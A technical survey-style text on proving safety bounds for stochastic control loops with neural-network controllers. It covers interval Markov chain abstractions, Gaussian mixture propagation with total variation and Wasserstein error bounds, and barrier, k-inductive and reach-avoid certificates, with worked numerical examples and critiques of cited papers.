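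The proof also gives a rate. If L is the largest change in any transition probability per unit of distance, cells of width w add at most Lw to the error at each step. An error of at most ε over T steps therefore requires a width of at most ε/(LT). In n dimensions, with a safe set of side l, the number of cells is about

(lLT/ε)ⁿ.

For the scalar loop, L is about 1 and l is 2, so Laurenti and Lahijanian's rate requires 200,000 cells for an error of 0.01 over 1,000 steps. By the estimate above, 200 cells reduce the error to about 0.001. They call their rate conservative and recommend computing both the upper and lower bounds and using the gap between them to measure the error.

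The number of small optimisation problems is the number of cells times the number of steps. For a fixed grid, doubling the horizon doubles the work. If the cells must also shrink in proportion to 1/T, as the general rate requires, the work grows like T² in one dimension and T⁵ in four. A contracting loop like the scalar loop doesn't need finer cells for longer horizons, because the slope of its bound exceeds the true slope by about the same percentage at any horizon.

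Dimension is usually the greater obstacle, since 200 cells along each axis make 1.6 billion cells in four dimensions. A barrier certificate needs only one optimisation and sometimes no grid, but finding a good one also becomes much harder as the dimension grows. Extra structure in an interval chain, such as transition probabilities that are products of one factor for each state variable, can let the verifier get tighter bounds with less computation.

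### Small errors over an infinite horizon

Tkachev and Abate show that a small one-step error gives no useful bound on the error over an infinite horizon. For example, a loop that can stay safe forever can be changed so that at each step, with a small probability δ, it ignores its normal behaviour and draws its next state from a distribution that can land outside the safe set. This changes the transition probabilities by at most δ. But every state now has a fixed minimum chance of failing at each step, so however small δ is, the probability of staying safe forever drops to 0, even from the best starting state, where it was 1.

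For example, if the scalar loop has uniform noise between −0.45 and 0.45, the next state from any safe state is at most 0.95 from the centre, so the loop never fails. If the loop is changed so that at each step the state jumps to 2 with probability one in a billion, it survives T steps with probability (1 − 10⁻⁹)^T. Its failure probability after a million steps is 0.1%, but it eventually fails with probability 1.

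The example also shows that a more careful proof couldn't remove the linear error term if it used only the fact that the one-step error is at most δ. That fact doesn't rule out the changed loop, whose failure probability grows by almost exactly δ per step at first. With cells of width 0.01, the one-point method has an error of about 0.0028 per step for this bounded-noise loop, so its bound becomes vacuous after about 360 steps, even though the original loop can't fail.

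An interval chain can avoid this problem. No safe state of the original loop can reach the unsafe set in one step, so the highest probability of that transition is zero from every cell. The recursion therefore keeps the failure bound at zero for every horizon. The intervals exclude the changed loop because its failure probability at each step is positive. In this example, one cell covering the whole safe set is enough.

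In other loops, only some cells may form a set that the process can't leave. The chain captures this as long as every transition out of the set has an upper bound of exactly zero. If even one bound on moving from the set to the unsafe set is 10⁻⁹, the set is no longer absorbing in the chain and the guarantee for all time can disappear, although the failure-probability bound over a million steps may still be excellent.

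Loose bounds on the network's output can make the bound on an exit probability positive when the true probability is zero. In the bounded-noise loop, the mean of the next state is at most 0.5 from the centre and the noise adds at most 0.45, which leaves a margin of 0.05. If the verifier's error in the mean is at most 0.05, every exit probability bound stays at zero. With an error of 0.06, the verifier must allow for a next state as far out as 1.01, which gives an exit probability of about 1.1% from the edge. No robust invariant set then fits inside the safe set, so the interval chain's failure bound tends to 1. Smaller cells can't fix this unless the output bounds also become tighter.

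Gracia and Lahijanian's method identifies transitions with zero probability without calculating a small probability. For each range of the noise, it computes a set that contains every state the system could reach from the starting cell. If none of these sets touches the destination, the upper bound on the transition's probability is exactly zero. Every zero found this way is correct, though the method may miss some because the computed sets can be larger than the true ones.

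Zeros are harder to establish from data, because a transition that never appears in a sample may still be possible. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that, for linear systems under its assumptions, enough sampled trajectories make every transition interval either exactly zero or clearly separated from zero. Its method for nonlinear systems, which relies on Lipschitz constants, has no such guarantee. Some intervals may include both zero and positive values, which leaves it unknown whether those transitions are possible. Over an infinite horizon, the lower bound on the failure probability may then be 0 and the upper bound 1.

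Gaussian noise gives a system a positive probability of leaving the safe set from any state, but a computer can round that probability to zero. If the scalar loop's noise had standard deviation 0.01, leaving from the edge of the safe set would take a disturbance of 50 standard deviations. The probability of this is about 10⁻⁵⁴⁵, which double-precision arithmetic stores as zero. The program would then report that the loop never fails, although it eventually fails with probability 1. Rounding every positive upper bound up to the next representable number prevents this error.

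## Propagating Gaussian mixtures over many steps

A finite abstraction divides the whole safe set into cells, including regions the state rarely visits. The fourth method propagates the state's distribution forward in time, so it needs detail only where the state is likely to be. For most neural control loops, this distribution has no exact formula, so the bound must include the approximation error.

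### Why the components multiply

A ReLU network divides the state space into pieces and applies an affine map, a linear map plus a constant, on each piece. Affine maps turn Gaussians into Gaussians. *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* (Adams and Venturi, 2026) uses these properties for networks of leaky ReLU neurons, which output a small fraction of a negative input instead of zero. A linear approximation of such a network is exact while the input stays on one piece.

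A Gaussian usually spreads over several pieces. If it has appreciable probability on four, each piece maps its share differently, so the next distribution has four parts, and the noise smooths each part into a bump. If each bump again spreads over four pieces, there are 16 parts after two steps and 4¹⁰, about a million, after ten. The parts also aren't exactly Gaussian, because each starts as a Gaussian cut off at the edges of a piece.

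The scalar loop avoids this because its two ReLU pieces have the same slope. An earlier variant does not, because it returns the state to zero within 0.2 of the centre and has slope 0.5 beyond that. After one step from the centre, the state is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.2. About 68% of the probability lies on the flat piece, which maps it to zero, while 16% lies on each side and shrinks towards the centre. This splits the Gaussian into three parts, and ten such splits give 59,049. Most of these parts nearly coincide, so a much smaller mixture can approximate the true distribution closely.

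### Replacing the mixture with points

Adams, Figueiredo and Laurenti (2025), in *Formal Uncertainty Propagation for Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Additive Noise*, keep the mixture small by repeating the following steps:

1. Choose a finite number of points, mostly where the current mixture has high probability, and assign every state to its nearest point.
2. Give each point the probability that the mixture assigns to the states nearest to it.
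3. Push the points through the closed loop. This takes one evaluation of the network per point, however many pieces it has.
4. Add the noise. Gaussian noise turns each point into a Gaussian centred on it, so the points become a new mixture.
5. Bound the distance between this mixture and the true distribution, and carry the bound into the next step.

With 100 points and a single Gaussian as noise, the mixture has at most 100 components at every step, or 200 if the noise is a mixture of two Gaussians. Adams and colleagues can also merge the pushed points into a few clusters before adding the noise. They then solve a linear program to find the distance between the points before and after merging, and add that distance to the error.

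In the scalar loop, the state has standard deviation 0.2 after the first step. The best three-point approximation puts probability 0.46 at 0 and 0.27 at each of ±0.245. The next step halves these points to 0 and ±0.122, and the noise turns each into a Gaussian. The resulting mixture has standard deviation 0.219, compared with the true value of 0.224.

The mixture puts the probability of being outside the safe set at 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, less than half the true 7.7 × 10⁻⁶, even though the approximation looks close. Moving nearby states to a single point removes some of their spread, and here this distorts the far tails most. A probability computed from the mixture is therefore not an upper bound until the verifier adds the error.

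### Total variation: errors that add up

One way to measure the error is the total variation distance. Figueiredo, Patane and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Propagation in Stochastic Systems via Mixture Models with Error Quantification*, divide the state space into regions, each with one representative point, and prove that

error at step t ≤ error at step t − 1 + Σ pₖdₖ.

Here pₖ is the probability of region k under the mixture. The other factor, dₖ, is the largest total variation distance between the next-state distribution from any state in the region and the one from the region's point.

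The proof separates the error carried over from earlier steps from the new error introduced by moving every state to its region's point. The old error doesn't grow, because applying the same random step to the true distribution and the mixture can't make them easier to tell apart. But the theorem doesn't account for old error shrinking, so the bound keeps rising even if the loop is strongly contracting.

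The one-point abstraction has a similar error term, but it uses the largest dₖ over all cells. The sum above weights each region by its probability, so a region the state seldom visits can be coarse. In the scalar loop, 200 equal regions give a new error of 0.005 per step, the same as the one-point abstraction. Making the regions narrower near the centre and wider near the boundary lowers this to about 0.003. In the variant with the flat piece, regions on that piece add no error, because all their states have the same next-state distribution. Only about a third of the probability lies elsewhere, so even equal regions give an error of about 0.0016.

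For Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in one dimension, two next-state means a distance d apart give a total variation distance of

erf(d / (2√2 σ)),

where erf is the standard error function. What matters is d measured in units of the noise, so small noise raises the error here as it does in the one-point abstraction. Figueiredo and colleagues measured the effect over one step of an unstable polynomial system with two state variables.

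| Noise variance | Error bound with about 120 components | Error bound after five refinements | Components after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.002 | 31,070 |
| 0.1 | 0.061 | 0.003 | 59,660 |
| 0.01 | 0.205 | 0.007 | 112,994 |
| 0.001 | 0.471 | 0.020 | 127,220 |

Every row used the same starting distribution, so with less noise, narrower Gaussians had to cover the same spread of states. Small noise does not increase the error if the spread shrinks in proportion. In the scalar loop starting from 0, halving the noise halves the spread of the state, and regions half as wide give the same error. Keeping the error small is difficult when the state spreads much more widely than one step's noise, as in slow loops, unstable loops and loops with an uncertain start.

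Small noise also affects the bound more than it affects the mixture. For a simulated car with low noise, samples from the mixture looked very similar to those from the true system, but a tight bound was hard to prove.

Refinement splits each region that contributes much error in half along every axis. With two state variables and low noise, each round roughly halves the error and quadruples the number of components. The program must then compute the probability of every region under every component, so the work per step rises about sixteenfold. Doubling the number of steps while keeping the final error fixed requires halving the error added at each step, so the whole calculation takes about 32 times as long.

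Figueiredo and colleagues tested horizons of five to ten steps. None of the four systems has a neural controller.

| System | State dimension | Horizon | Error bound at first step | Error bound at last step | Last step with an evenly spaced grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, two-peaked start | 2 | 10 | 0.004 | 0.061 | 0.092 |
| Unstable polynomial | 2 | 7 | 0.004 | 0.099 | 0.179 |
| Linear, uniform noise | 2 | 5 | 0.004 | 0.041 | 0.048 |
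| Car at constant speed | 3 | 5 | 0.028 | 0.198 | 1.00 |

Adaptive regions matter most for the car, where an even grid of the same size gives no information. With uniform noise, adaptive and even grids have the same average error over the five steps. For the polynomial system, the error averages 0.014 per step, more than three times its first-step value, so extrapolating from the first step would underestimate it.

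### The quadratic trap

Each of these errors applies to the distribution at a single step. Adding the error to the probability that the mixture assigns to the unsafe set bounds the marginal violation probability at that step. Summing these bounds over all steps, by the union bound, limits the probability of any violation within the horizon, but the total error grows much faster than the horizon.

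Suppose each step adds 0.0001 of new error, so the error at step t is 0.0001t. Summing over T steps gives

0.0001 × (1 + 2 + … + T) = 0.00005 × T(T + 1),

which passes 1 at step 141 even if the mixture never gives the unsafe set any probability. The sum charges the error made at step 1 again at every later step, up to T times in all.

The remedy is to move the part of the mixture that lies in the unsafe set into a separate "failed" total after each step and continue with the rest. No region may cross the edge of the safe set. The theorem still holds with "failed" as one extra state that the process never leaves, because merging all unsafe outcomes can't increase a total variation distance. The failure probability over T steps is then the probability of a single event, being in the failed state at step T, so it is at most the failed total plus the error at step T. That error is 0.0001T, which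 reaches 1 only at step 10,000.

| Horizon T | Error when summing marginals | Error when removing unsafe probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 50.5% | 1% |
| 141 | Vacuous | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | Vacuous | 10% |

In the scalar loop with 200 equal regions, the summed error passes 1 at step 20. Removing unsafe probability delays this to step 200, the same horizon as the one-point abstraction. With equal regions, both methods use the same finite chain, but one runs forwards from the start and the other runs backwards from the horizon.

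For the linear system with a two-peaked starting distribution, Figueiredo and colleagues bound the probability of being inside an obstacle at each of ten steps. The proven bounds at steps 5 to 8 are 21.5%, 42.1%, 25.6% and 8.5%, compared with 18.4%, 38.0%, 20.9% and 3.5% in 10,000 simulated runs. No simulated run was inside an obstacle at any other step, but the bound at step 10 is still 6.2%, nearly all of it approximation error.

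The paper presents these as bounds on the marginals, and they are good ones. But the ten bounds add up to 115%, so their sum gives no useful bound on the probability of hitting the obstacle at least once. About 34 of those percentage points come from counting approximation error repeatedly. If the verifier removed unsafe probability instead, the final error would be about 6%. The true failure probability is at most about 81%, the sum of the simulated marginals, so the bound would be at most about 93%. That bound is weak, but the system does hit the obstacle often.

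### Wasserstein distance: errors that can fade

The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. These papers use the root mean square of the distances moved, under the plan that makes it smallest. Two point masses 0.001 apart have a Wasserstein distance of 0.001 but a total variation distance of 1.

One step of a loop with Lipschitz constant L multiplies the old Wasserstein error by at most L, because it stretches every distance by at most that factor. Adding the same independent noise to both distributions doesn't increase the distance, so

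error at step t ≤ L × (error at step t − 1) + new error.

Suppose each step adds a new error of 0.001. With L = 0.5, the total rises to 0.0015 and then 0.00175, but always stays below 0.002. With L = 1, it grows linearly and reaches 0.05 after 50 steps. With L = 1.1, it reaches about 1.16 after 50 steps, which is more than the distance from the centre of the scalar loop's safe set to its edge.

L in this formula is whatever value the verifier can prove. Analysing the scalar loop's system and controller separately gives L = 1.3, which would make the proven total after 50 steps about 1,660 instead of 0.002.

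Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance*, reduce this problem by treating each point separately. For a point c, they look for constants α and β such that, for every state x,

|f(x) − f(c)|² ≤ α|x − c|² + β.

Choosing β = 0 and α = L² gives the ordinary Lipschitz bound. If the network's output is bounded, we can instead set α = 0 and β to the largest possible squared difference, so the old error no longer contributes at that point. A large β at an unlikely point adds little to the bound because the error formula weights it by the point's probability. The algorithm starts with β = 0 at every point, then switches points to α = 0 for as long as the bound improves, starting with the point that has the largest α.

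| System | Constants | Error bound, step 1 | Step 10 | Step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-network layer, 3 dimensions | Global L | 0.202 | 0.345 | 0.356 |
| Neural-network layer, 3 dimensions | Point by point | 0.121 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Mountain Car, an underpowered car on a slope | Global L | 0.063 | 99.0 | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Mountain Car, an underpowered car on a slope | Point by point | 0.055 | 3.00 | 3.18 |
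| Four connected water tanks, linear | Either | 0.152 | 0.517 | 0.479 |

The global bound for Mountain Car roughly doubles at every step. The refined bound levels off because the car's next state is bounded, so it mainly reflects the size of the range the car can occupy. It is still far from tight at step 50, where it is about 47 times the distance of 0.068 estimated from simulations. For the network layer, the bound is 0.160 and the estimated distance is 0.010.

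This method replaces the noise, as well as the state, with points, so the number of combinations of state and noise points grows quickly. Adams and colleagues avoid these combinations by keeping the noise Gaussian. They also allow for noise and starting distributions known only to within a given Wasserstein distance. Uncertainty about the noise adds its full distance to the error at every step.

The tests run for 20 steps. One tested system is a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons that imitates a pendulum. Its final error bound is 0.554 with 10 points merged into one cluster, and 0.355 with 1,000 points and 10 clusters. Using 100 times as many points and 10 times as many clusters therefore lowers the bound by only about a third.

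Raising the uncertainty about the noise by 0.099 per step raises the pendulum's final error by 2.065, which implies an effective L of about 1.004. The error therefore grows without limit. At this rate, an error of 0.423 after 20 steps would reach about 1.1 after 50. Adams and colleagues attribute the growth to the difficulty of finding tight constants for a neural network.

A second loop shrinks the state by a factor of 0.8 and rotates it in opposite directions in the left and right halves of the plane. Its reported errors change almost exactly as the formula predicts for L = 0.8. But as defined in the paper, this map jumps at the line between the halves. For example, two states at height −0.5, on opposite sides of the line and 0.002 apart, map to points about 0.3 apart. Such a map has no finite Lipschitz constant, so a valid bound would need a positive β for points near the line, and the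 reported contraction doesn't seem to include one.

### From a distance to a probability

A Wasserstein bound limits how far probability may have moved, but it doesn't directly bound the probability of a set. A small movement can carry a lot of probability across the edge of the unsafe set if much of it lies near that edge. The noise limits this because it spreads out every component, which bounds the probability in any thin strip along the edge.

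Prattis, Laurenti and Dabiri (2026), in *Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Mixture Uncertainty Propagation*, give a formula for a set with a single flat boundary. In one dimension, if the Wasserstein error is W and the noise has standard deviation σ, the true and approximate probabilities differ by at most

√(0.8 W/σ).

Because of the square root, guaranteeing a small difference takes many points. In the scalar loop, about 190 well-placed points give an error of W = 0.002, but the formula still allows a difference of 8.9 percentage points at each boundary. With two boundaries, the bound from summing the marginals becomes vacuous at step 6. Reducing the difference to 10⁻⁵, which is still close to the size of the marginal itself, would take about 15 billion points.

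Widening the unsafe set by a margin r gives a much better bound here. If the true state is unsafe, either the matching state in the mixture is within r of the unsafe set, or the two states are more than r apart. The second event has probability at most (W/r)², so

true unsafe probability ≤ mixture's probability of the widened set + (W/r)².

With W = 0.002 and r = 0.14, both terms are about 0.0002, and the marginal bound is 0.0004. Because the Wasserstein error doesn't grow in this loop, the same bound holds at every step, and the sum reaches 1 and becomes vacuous near step 2,500. Using ten times as many points lowers the marginal bound to about 0.000055 and keeps the sum below 1 for about 18,000 steps. The sum of the exact marginals stays below 1 for 67,000 steps.

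For the neural pendulum, the noise has a standard deviation of at most 0.022 in any direction. Even with the best reported error, 0.355, the square-root formula gives a vacuous bound of more than 3. The result is useful only when the trajectory stays far from the unsafe set. For example, if nearly all of the mixture were at least 2 units away, widening would bound the marginal failure probability by about 3%.

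Removing unsafe probability is harder to combine with Wasserstein bounds, because two almost identical states can lie on either side of the unsafe set's boundary. One has then failed and the other hasn't, and later contraction can't undo that. The verifier can sum marginal bounds, as above, or track mismatches in failure status in a separate term that never shrinks. Either way, the failure bound rises with the horizon, even though contraction keeps the position error small.

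### Mixtures in planning and in repeated networks

Prattis and colleagues use mixtures inside model predictive control, where the controller repeatedly plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first action and plans again. Their planner uses three points per step. It plans 10 steps ahead for a two-dimensional system with two vortices and 15 steps for a planar robot, and requires each constraint to hold with probability 0.99 at each step. Because this requirement applies to each step separately, even an exact plan could violate a given constraint at least once with probability up to 10% or 15%, respectively.

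All controllers ran on the same 20 disturbance sequences. In the vortex system, the mixture planner never violated a constraint, and with single-peaked noise its average cost was 29.6, compared with 46.6 for a planner that uses one Gaussian. Even with no violations in 20 runs, the failure probability could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. For the robot with two-peaked noise, the mixture planner violated its constraint by 0.07 on average, while the single-Gaussian planner had no violations but a higher cost.

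Prattis and colleagues prove that, with enough components, a plan will meet the true constraints if they are linear, but three points are far too few for this guarantee. The robot's noise has variance 0.001, and its constraint allows a 1% violation probability. By the square-root formula, the Wasserstein error would have to be below 4 × 10⁻⁶, even if the mixture predicted no violations. The best placement of three points along a single direction already leaves an error of about 0.014, more than 3,000 times too large. The theorem doesn't cover the obstacles in the vortex system, because they are ellipses. It also applies only to a fixed plan, not to a controller that replans at every step. Prattis and colleagues attribute the robot's violations to both this replanning and the small number of points.

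Adams and Venturi study networks that predict a system's next state and then take that prediction as input. The uncertainty comes from the starting state and the network's weights, which are random but fixed throughout a run. Drawing new weights at each step would model a different system, because a bad draw of fixed weights affects every step. Fixed weights also become correlated with the state, and the state alone is no longer a Markov process.

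Following a single Gaussian through the network fails after relatively few steps because its variance grows out of control. Adams and Venturi instead follow many particles, each with its own small Gaussian. From time to time they draw a new particle from each Gaussian and reset that Gaussian's spread to zero. The Gaussians outgrow the region where the linear approximation works if the resets are too far apart, but resetting too often keeps the cloud of particles too narrow and understates the uncertainty.

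They report accurate predictions for the Lorenz-63 system, a standard chaotic model with three variables, and for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which has a high-dimensional state. The predictions stay accurate through the predictability horizon, the time over which forecasts of a chaotic system remain meaningful. But the particles are random samples, so the distribution is an estimate. Using it to bound a failure probability would require a proven limit on the errors from sampling, linear approximation and resetting.

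## Certifying safety for all time

Most of the bounds so far rise with the horizon because each step adds a marginal violation probability, a rise in the certificate or an approximation error. A bound for all time needs a proof in which these additions stop. When the safe set contains an absorbing set, verifiers look for such a proof in two main ways. They search for a barrier certificate whose expected value never rises, or they find a set that the loop can't leave and bound the probability of reaching it safely.

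### Certificates that never rise

If the largest expected rise per step, β, is 0, the barrier bound B(x₀) + βT does not depend on the horizon T, and the probability that a loop starting at x₀ ever fails is at most B(x₀). This is a case of Ville's inequality (1939): the probability that a non-negative supermartingale starting at s ever reaches c is at most s/c.

The proof follows B along a trajectory and freezes its value at the first unsafe state. The expected value of the resulting quantity never rises, because B doesn't rise on average from safe states and a frozen value stays constant. At any step T, the expected value is therefore at most B(x₀). The quantity is at least 1 on trajectories that have failed by then and at least 0 on all others, so the probability of failure by step T is also at most B(x₀). The same bound holds for every T, so it also holds for all time.

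In principle, this method can give an exact bound, because the true probability of ever failing, as a function of the starting state, is itself a certificate with β = 0. It equals 1 on unsafe states, and from any safe state its expected next value equals its current value. Every other certificate of this kind gives a bound at least as high.

The function x² is one such certificate for the scalar loop with noise proportional to the state, where the next state is 0.5x + 0.2xw and w is standard Gaussian noise. It shows that the probability of ever failing is at most 1% from any starting state within 0.1 of the centre. Higher powers of x, up to a limit, extend this guarantee to more starting states.

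| Certificate | Expected next value as a multiple of the present one | Furthest start with a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| x⁸ | 0.049 | 0.56 |
| x³⁰ | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| x³² | 1.48 | Not a valid certificate |

At the 32nd power, rare disturbances that enlarge the state count for so much that the expected value rises from every state except 0.

For the original scalar loop with additive Gaussian noise, no such certificate gives a useful bound. Suppose the lowest value of B on the safe set is m < 1. From every safe state, the loop has a probability of at least 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ of leaving the safe set in one step, and B is at least 1 outside it. From the state where B equals m, the expected next value is therefore at least m + 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ × (1 − m), which is above m, so β can't be 0. The only functions whose expected value never rises are at least 1 everywhere, such as the constant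 1, so their bounds are vacuous and a longer search won't find a better certificate.

### Allowing a rise at single steps

Some loops become safer over several steps but not at every step. *k*-inductive certificates allow for this. The expected value of B may rise by up to c in one step, but k steps later it must be no higher than it was at the start. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024), which applies these certificates to loops with neural controllers, bounds the probability of ever failing by

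kB(x₀) + k(k − 1)c/2.

For k = 2, this follows from treating even and odd steps separately. Along the even steps, B starts at B(x₀) and never rises on average, so Ville's inequality bounds the probability of a violation at any even step by B(x₀). Along the odd steps, the expected value of B starts at no more than B(x₀) + c, so the corresponding bound is B(x₀) + c. The union bound then gives 2B(x₀) + c. For larger k there are k such sequences, and the bounds on their starting values add up to the formula above. The conditions must hold at unsafe states too, because a trajectory may pass through one between two steps of the same sequence.

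Because c is multiplied by roughly k²/2, k can't be large. The bound stays at or below 1 only while

k ≤ [c − 2B(x₀) + √((c − 2B(x₀))² + 8c)] / (2c).

If B(x₀) and c are both 0.01, k can be at most 13. The bound is 91% at k = 13, compared with 3% at k = 2.

One example is a loop with two state variables, p and q. The next p is 1.2q and the next q is 0.5p, each multiplied by its own random factor with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. The loop is safe while p² + q² is below 1. From a state with p = 0, the expected value of p² + q² rises by 45% at the next step, so p² + q² isn't an ordinary certificate. But from every state, its expected value after two steps is 37% of its starting value.

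A k-inductive certificate can always be turned into an ordinary one by adding up its expected values at steps 0 to k − 1. The expected value of this sum doesn't rise from one step to the next, because each step removes B at the present state and adds the expected value of B k steps ahead, which is no higher. In the example, the sum is about 1.25p² + 2.45q², an ordinary certificate that gives a failure bound of 2.5% from p = 0, q = 0.1. So whenever k-induction can prove safety, some ordinary certificate can too. The advantage of k-induction is that B can be simpler and easier to find, but the verifier then has to bound an expected value over k successive disturbances.

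### Training and checking neural certificates

The same paper's tool, UniQQ, trains neural networks as certificates. The noise in its experiments is a bounded, uniformly distributed error in the state that the controller receives. The paper assumes that the system never leaves a known bounded region, which contains both safe and unsafe states.

UniQQ first tries to prove that failure is impossible by finding a function that is at most 0 on starting states and positive on unsafe ones. No disturbance may raise the function from 0 or below to a positive value. If training doesn't find such a function in time, UniQQ looks for a certificate that bounds the failure probability for all time. If the guaranteed safety probability is below a chosen threshold, it looks for a bound over a finite horizon instead.

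The tests cover a pendulum, a pole on a cart and two standard control benchmarks called Tora and B1. No simulated run failed for the pole with an error of up to 0.01 or for Tora with an error of up to 0.02. In both cases, training produced 2-inductive certificates that rule out failure, but no ordinary ones. As the errors grow, the outcome becomes "unknown", which means only that training produced no proof.

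For the probabilistic certificates, the paper reports the average guarantee over 10,000 randomly chosen starting states, and simulated results lie between its upper and lower bounds. An average of 90% could mean a guarantee of 100% from nine tenths of the starting states and none from the rest. The relevant guarantee for a particular starting state x₀ is 1 − B(x₀).

Training an ordinary certificate for a lower bound on safety takes 5 to 39 minutes, depending on the system. Training 2-inductive certificates is about 25% faster on average, but their bounds are looser. Adding a penalty when the certified probability falls below the simulated one improves the lower bounds by 47.5% on average. The simulations only guide training, so the certificate still has to pass a separate check.

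That check covers a continuum of states by testing a grid on which every state lies within τ of some point. At each safe grid point, the expected value of B must fall by at least

ζ = τL_B(1 + L_f(1 + L_π)),

where L_B, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the system and the controller. Moving from a grid point to a nearby state changes B by at most τL_B and its expected next value by at most the rest of ζ. A fall of ζ at the grid point therefore rules out a rise at the nearby state.

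This margin causes a problem where B is lowest. No next state can have a lower value, so B can't fall on average. The nearest grid point has a value at most τL_B higher, but the test requires a fall of more than that. Any certificate that passes at every safe grid point must therefore be at least 1 − τL_B everywhere, which limits the guaranteed safety probability to τL_B. This limit is close to zero on a fine grid, so a useful bound needs an exception for the states where B is lowest.

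The loop with proportional noise shows how large this exception has to be. Let B be x², capped at 1, and let τ be 0.001. Then L_B is 2 and the loop shrinks distances by half on average, so the required fall is about 0.003. The actual fall is about 0.71x², which is large enough only if the state is at least 0.065 from the centre. Halving τ reduces this distance to 0.046, but no grid reduces it to zero. A short algebraic proof covers the remaining states here, but a neural certificate's formula may be too complicated for such a proof.

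Two of the paper's other theorems also have problems with their conditions. One gives a lower bound on the probability of ever failing, using a function between 0 and 1 that grows on average until failure. As printed, its conditions contradict each other because they require the function to be higher at the start than on unsafe states. Dropping that requirement makes the theorem valid. The other, an exponential bound for finite horizons, is Kushner's second formula without the condition that makes it valid.

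### Reaching a target first

One way to avoid the problem at the lowest point is to exclude a target region from the check. *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) surveys a method that does this. A learner trains a neural controller and a neural certificate together, and a verifier checks the certificate. If the check fails at some states, the verifier returns them and the learner tries again.

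The certificate is called a reach-avoid supermartingale. For a chosen probability p below 1, it is a continuous function V with these properties:

- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 on starting states.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) on unsafe states.
- From every state outside the target where V is at most 1/(1 − p), the expected next value is lower by at least some fixed ε above 0.

The loop then reaches the target without first becoming unsafe with probability at least p. By Ville's inequality, V rises from 1 to 1/(1 − p) with probability at most 1 − p. V is never negative, so it also can't keep falling by ε forever, and on average either the loop reaches the target or V reaches 1/(1 − p) within 1/ε steps.

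The target is essential to this argument. Chatterjee and colleagues note that an empty target turns the certificate into an ordinary barrier certificate with a stricter condition. But no function can meet that condition when p > 0. V couldn't fall forever, so it would have to reach 1/(1 − p) with probability 1, but Ville's inequality limits that probability to 1 − p.

To check the fourth property, the verifier again uses a grid with a margin. It must also bound the expected value of a neural network over random disturbances, because no general formula for that value is known. It divides the disturbances into cells and uses interval arithmetic to bound the network's output over each cell. It then bounds each cell's contribution to the expected value and adds these bounds to get an upper bound on the total.

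The guarantee covers only the time until the loop reaches the target. Even the original scalar loop has such a certificate, although Gaussian noise eventually pushes its state out of the safe set with probability 1. Suppose the target is the interval from −0.3 to 0.3, and V is 4x², capped at 4. V is at most 1 for starts within 0.5 of the centre and equals 4 on unsafe states, which corresponds to p = 0.75. Outside the target, the expected value of V falls by at least 0.11 per step. The loop therefore reaches the target safely with probability at least 0.75, and the average time to reach it or fail is at most about nine steps.

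However, the same certificate guarantees safety for all time if the target is absorbing and lies entirely within the safe set. A loop that reaches the target safely then stays there, so with probability at least p it never fails. Readers can treat a reported reach-avoid probability as the probability of staying safe forever only if the report separately shows that both conditions hold.

The fixed fall ε also determines how fine the grid must be. In the example, V has a Lipschitz constant of 8, so the margin is about 12τ. The margin stays below 0.11 only if every state is within about 0.009 of a grid point. That takes fewer than a hundred points in one dimension, but the same spacing in four dimensions would take about 150 million.

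### An invariant set and a safe way into it

The second main approach starts with a robust invariant set inside the safe set. The verifier then bounds the probability that a trajectory starting outside this set reaches it before failing. Neural certificates can handle both steps. The states where UniQQ's certificate for ruling out failure is at most 0 form such a set, provided the check covers all of them. A reach-avoid supermartingale with this set as its target then bounds the probability of reaching it.

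Wu and colleagues use a system that shows how much the second part can add. Its state is a point in the plane, and it is safe while its distance r from the centre is at most 1. Each step multiplies r by

|0.5 + (0.4 + r²)d|,

where d is a random disturbance between −1 and 1. If r² is at most 0.1, this factor can't exceed 1, so the disc with r² ≤ 0.1 is a robust invariant set. It covers 10% of the safe area, and no larger robust invariant set exists. An analysis of the worst possible disturbances therefore proves nothing about the other 90%.

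But large disturbances are rare, because d follows a bell-shaped Beta distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.07. Even from the outer edge of the safe set, the state can leave at the next step only if the disturbance exceeds 0.357, which has a probability of about one in ten million. A typical step halves the state's distance from the centre, so the state usually enters the invariant disc within two steps.

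When the distribution is known, Tkachev and Abate's decay bound reduces the problem to a finite horizon. The region between the disc and the outer edge contains no absorbing set, so the probability of remaining there falls geometrically. By a rough calculation, it is at most about 12% over two steps and below 10⁻⁹ after 20. The probability of ever failing is then at most the probability of failing within 20 steps, plus 10⁻⁹. A finite abstraction or a time-limited certificate can bound the 20-step probability.

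### Using sampled disturbances

Wu and colleagues need only the range of the disturbance distribution and a set of independent samples from it. Their method finds the invariant set from the range alone, using a function that is negative on unsafe states. Wherever this function is non-negative, it has to stay non-negative under every disturbance in the range.

For the path into the invariant set, they look for a function h that is at most 0 on unsafe states. At every safe state outside the invariant set, each sampled disturbance has to multiply h by at least γ, a chosen number above 1. As long as this continues, a trajectory that starts with h at least β stays safe, because h stays positive. If H is the highest value of h outside the invariant set, the trajectory must enter that set within

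K = ⌊log_γ(H/β)⌋ + 1

steps, since h can't keep growing beyond H. (Here β is a starting level of h, not the rise of a barrier certificate.)

New disturbances may not behave like the samples. Scenario theory, which gives guarantees for solutions fitted to random samples, limits how often this happens. If the number of samples is at least

(2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m + 1),

where m is the number of adjustable coefficients in h, then with confidence 1 − δ a new disturbance satisfies the growth condition at every relevant state with probability at least 1 − ε. The loop then enters the invariant set safely, and stays safe forever, with probability at least (1 − ε)^K.

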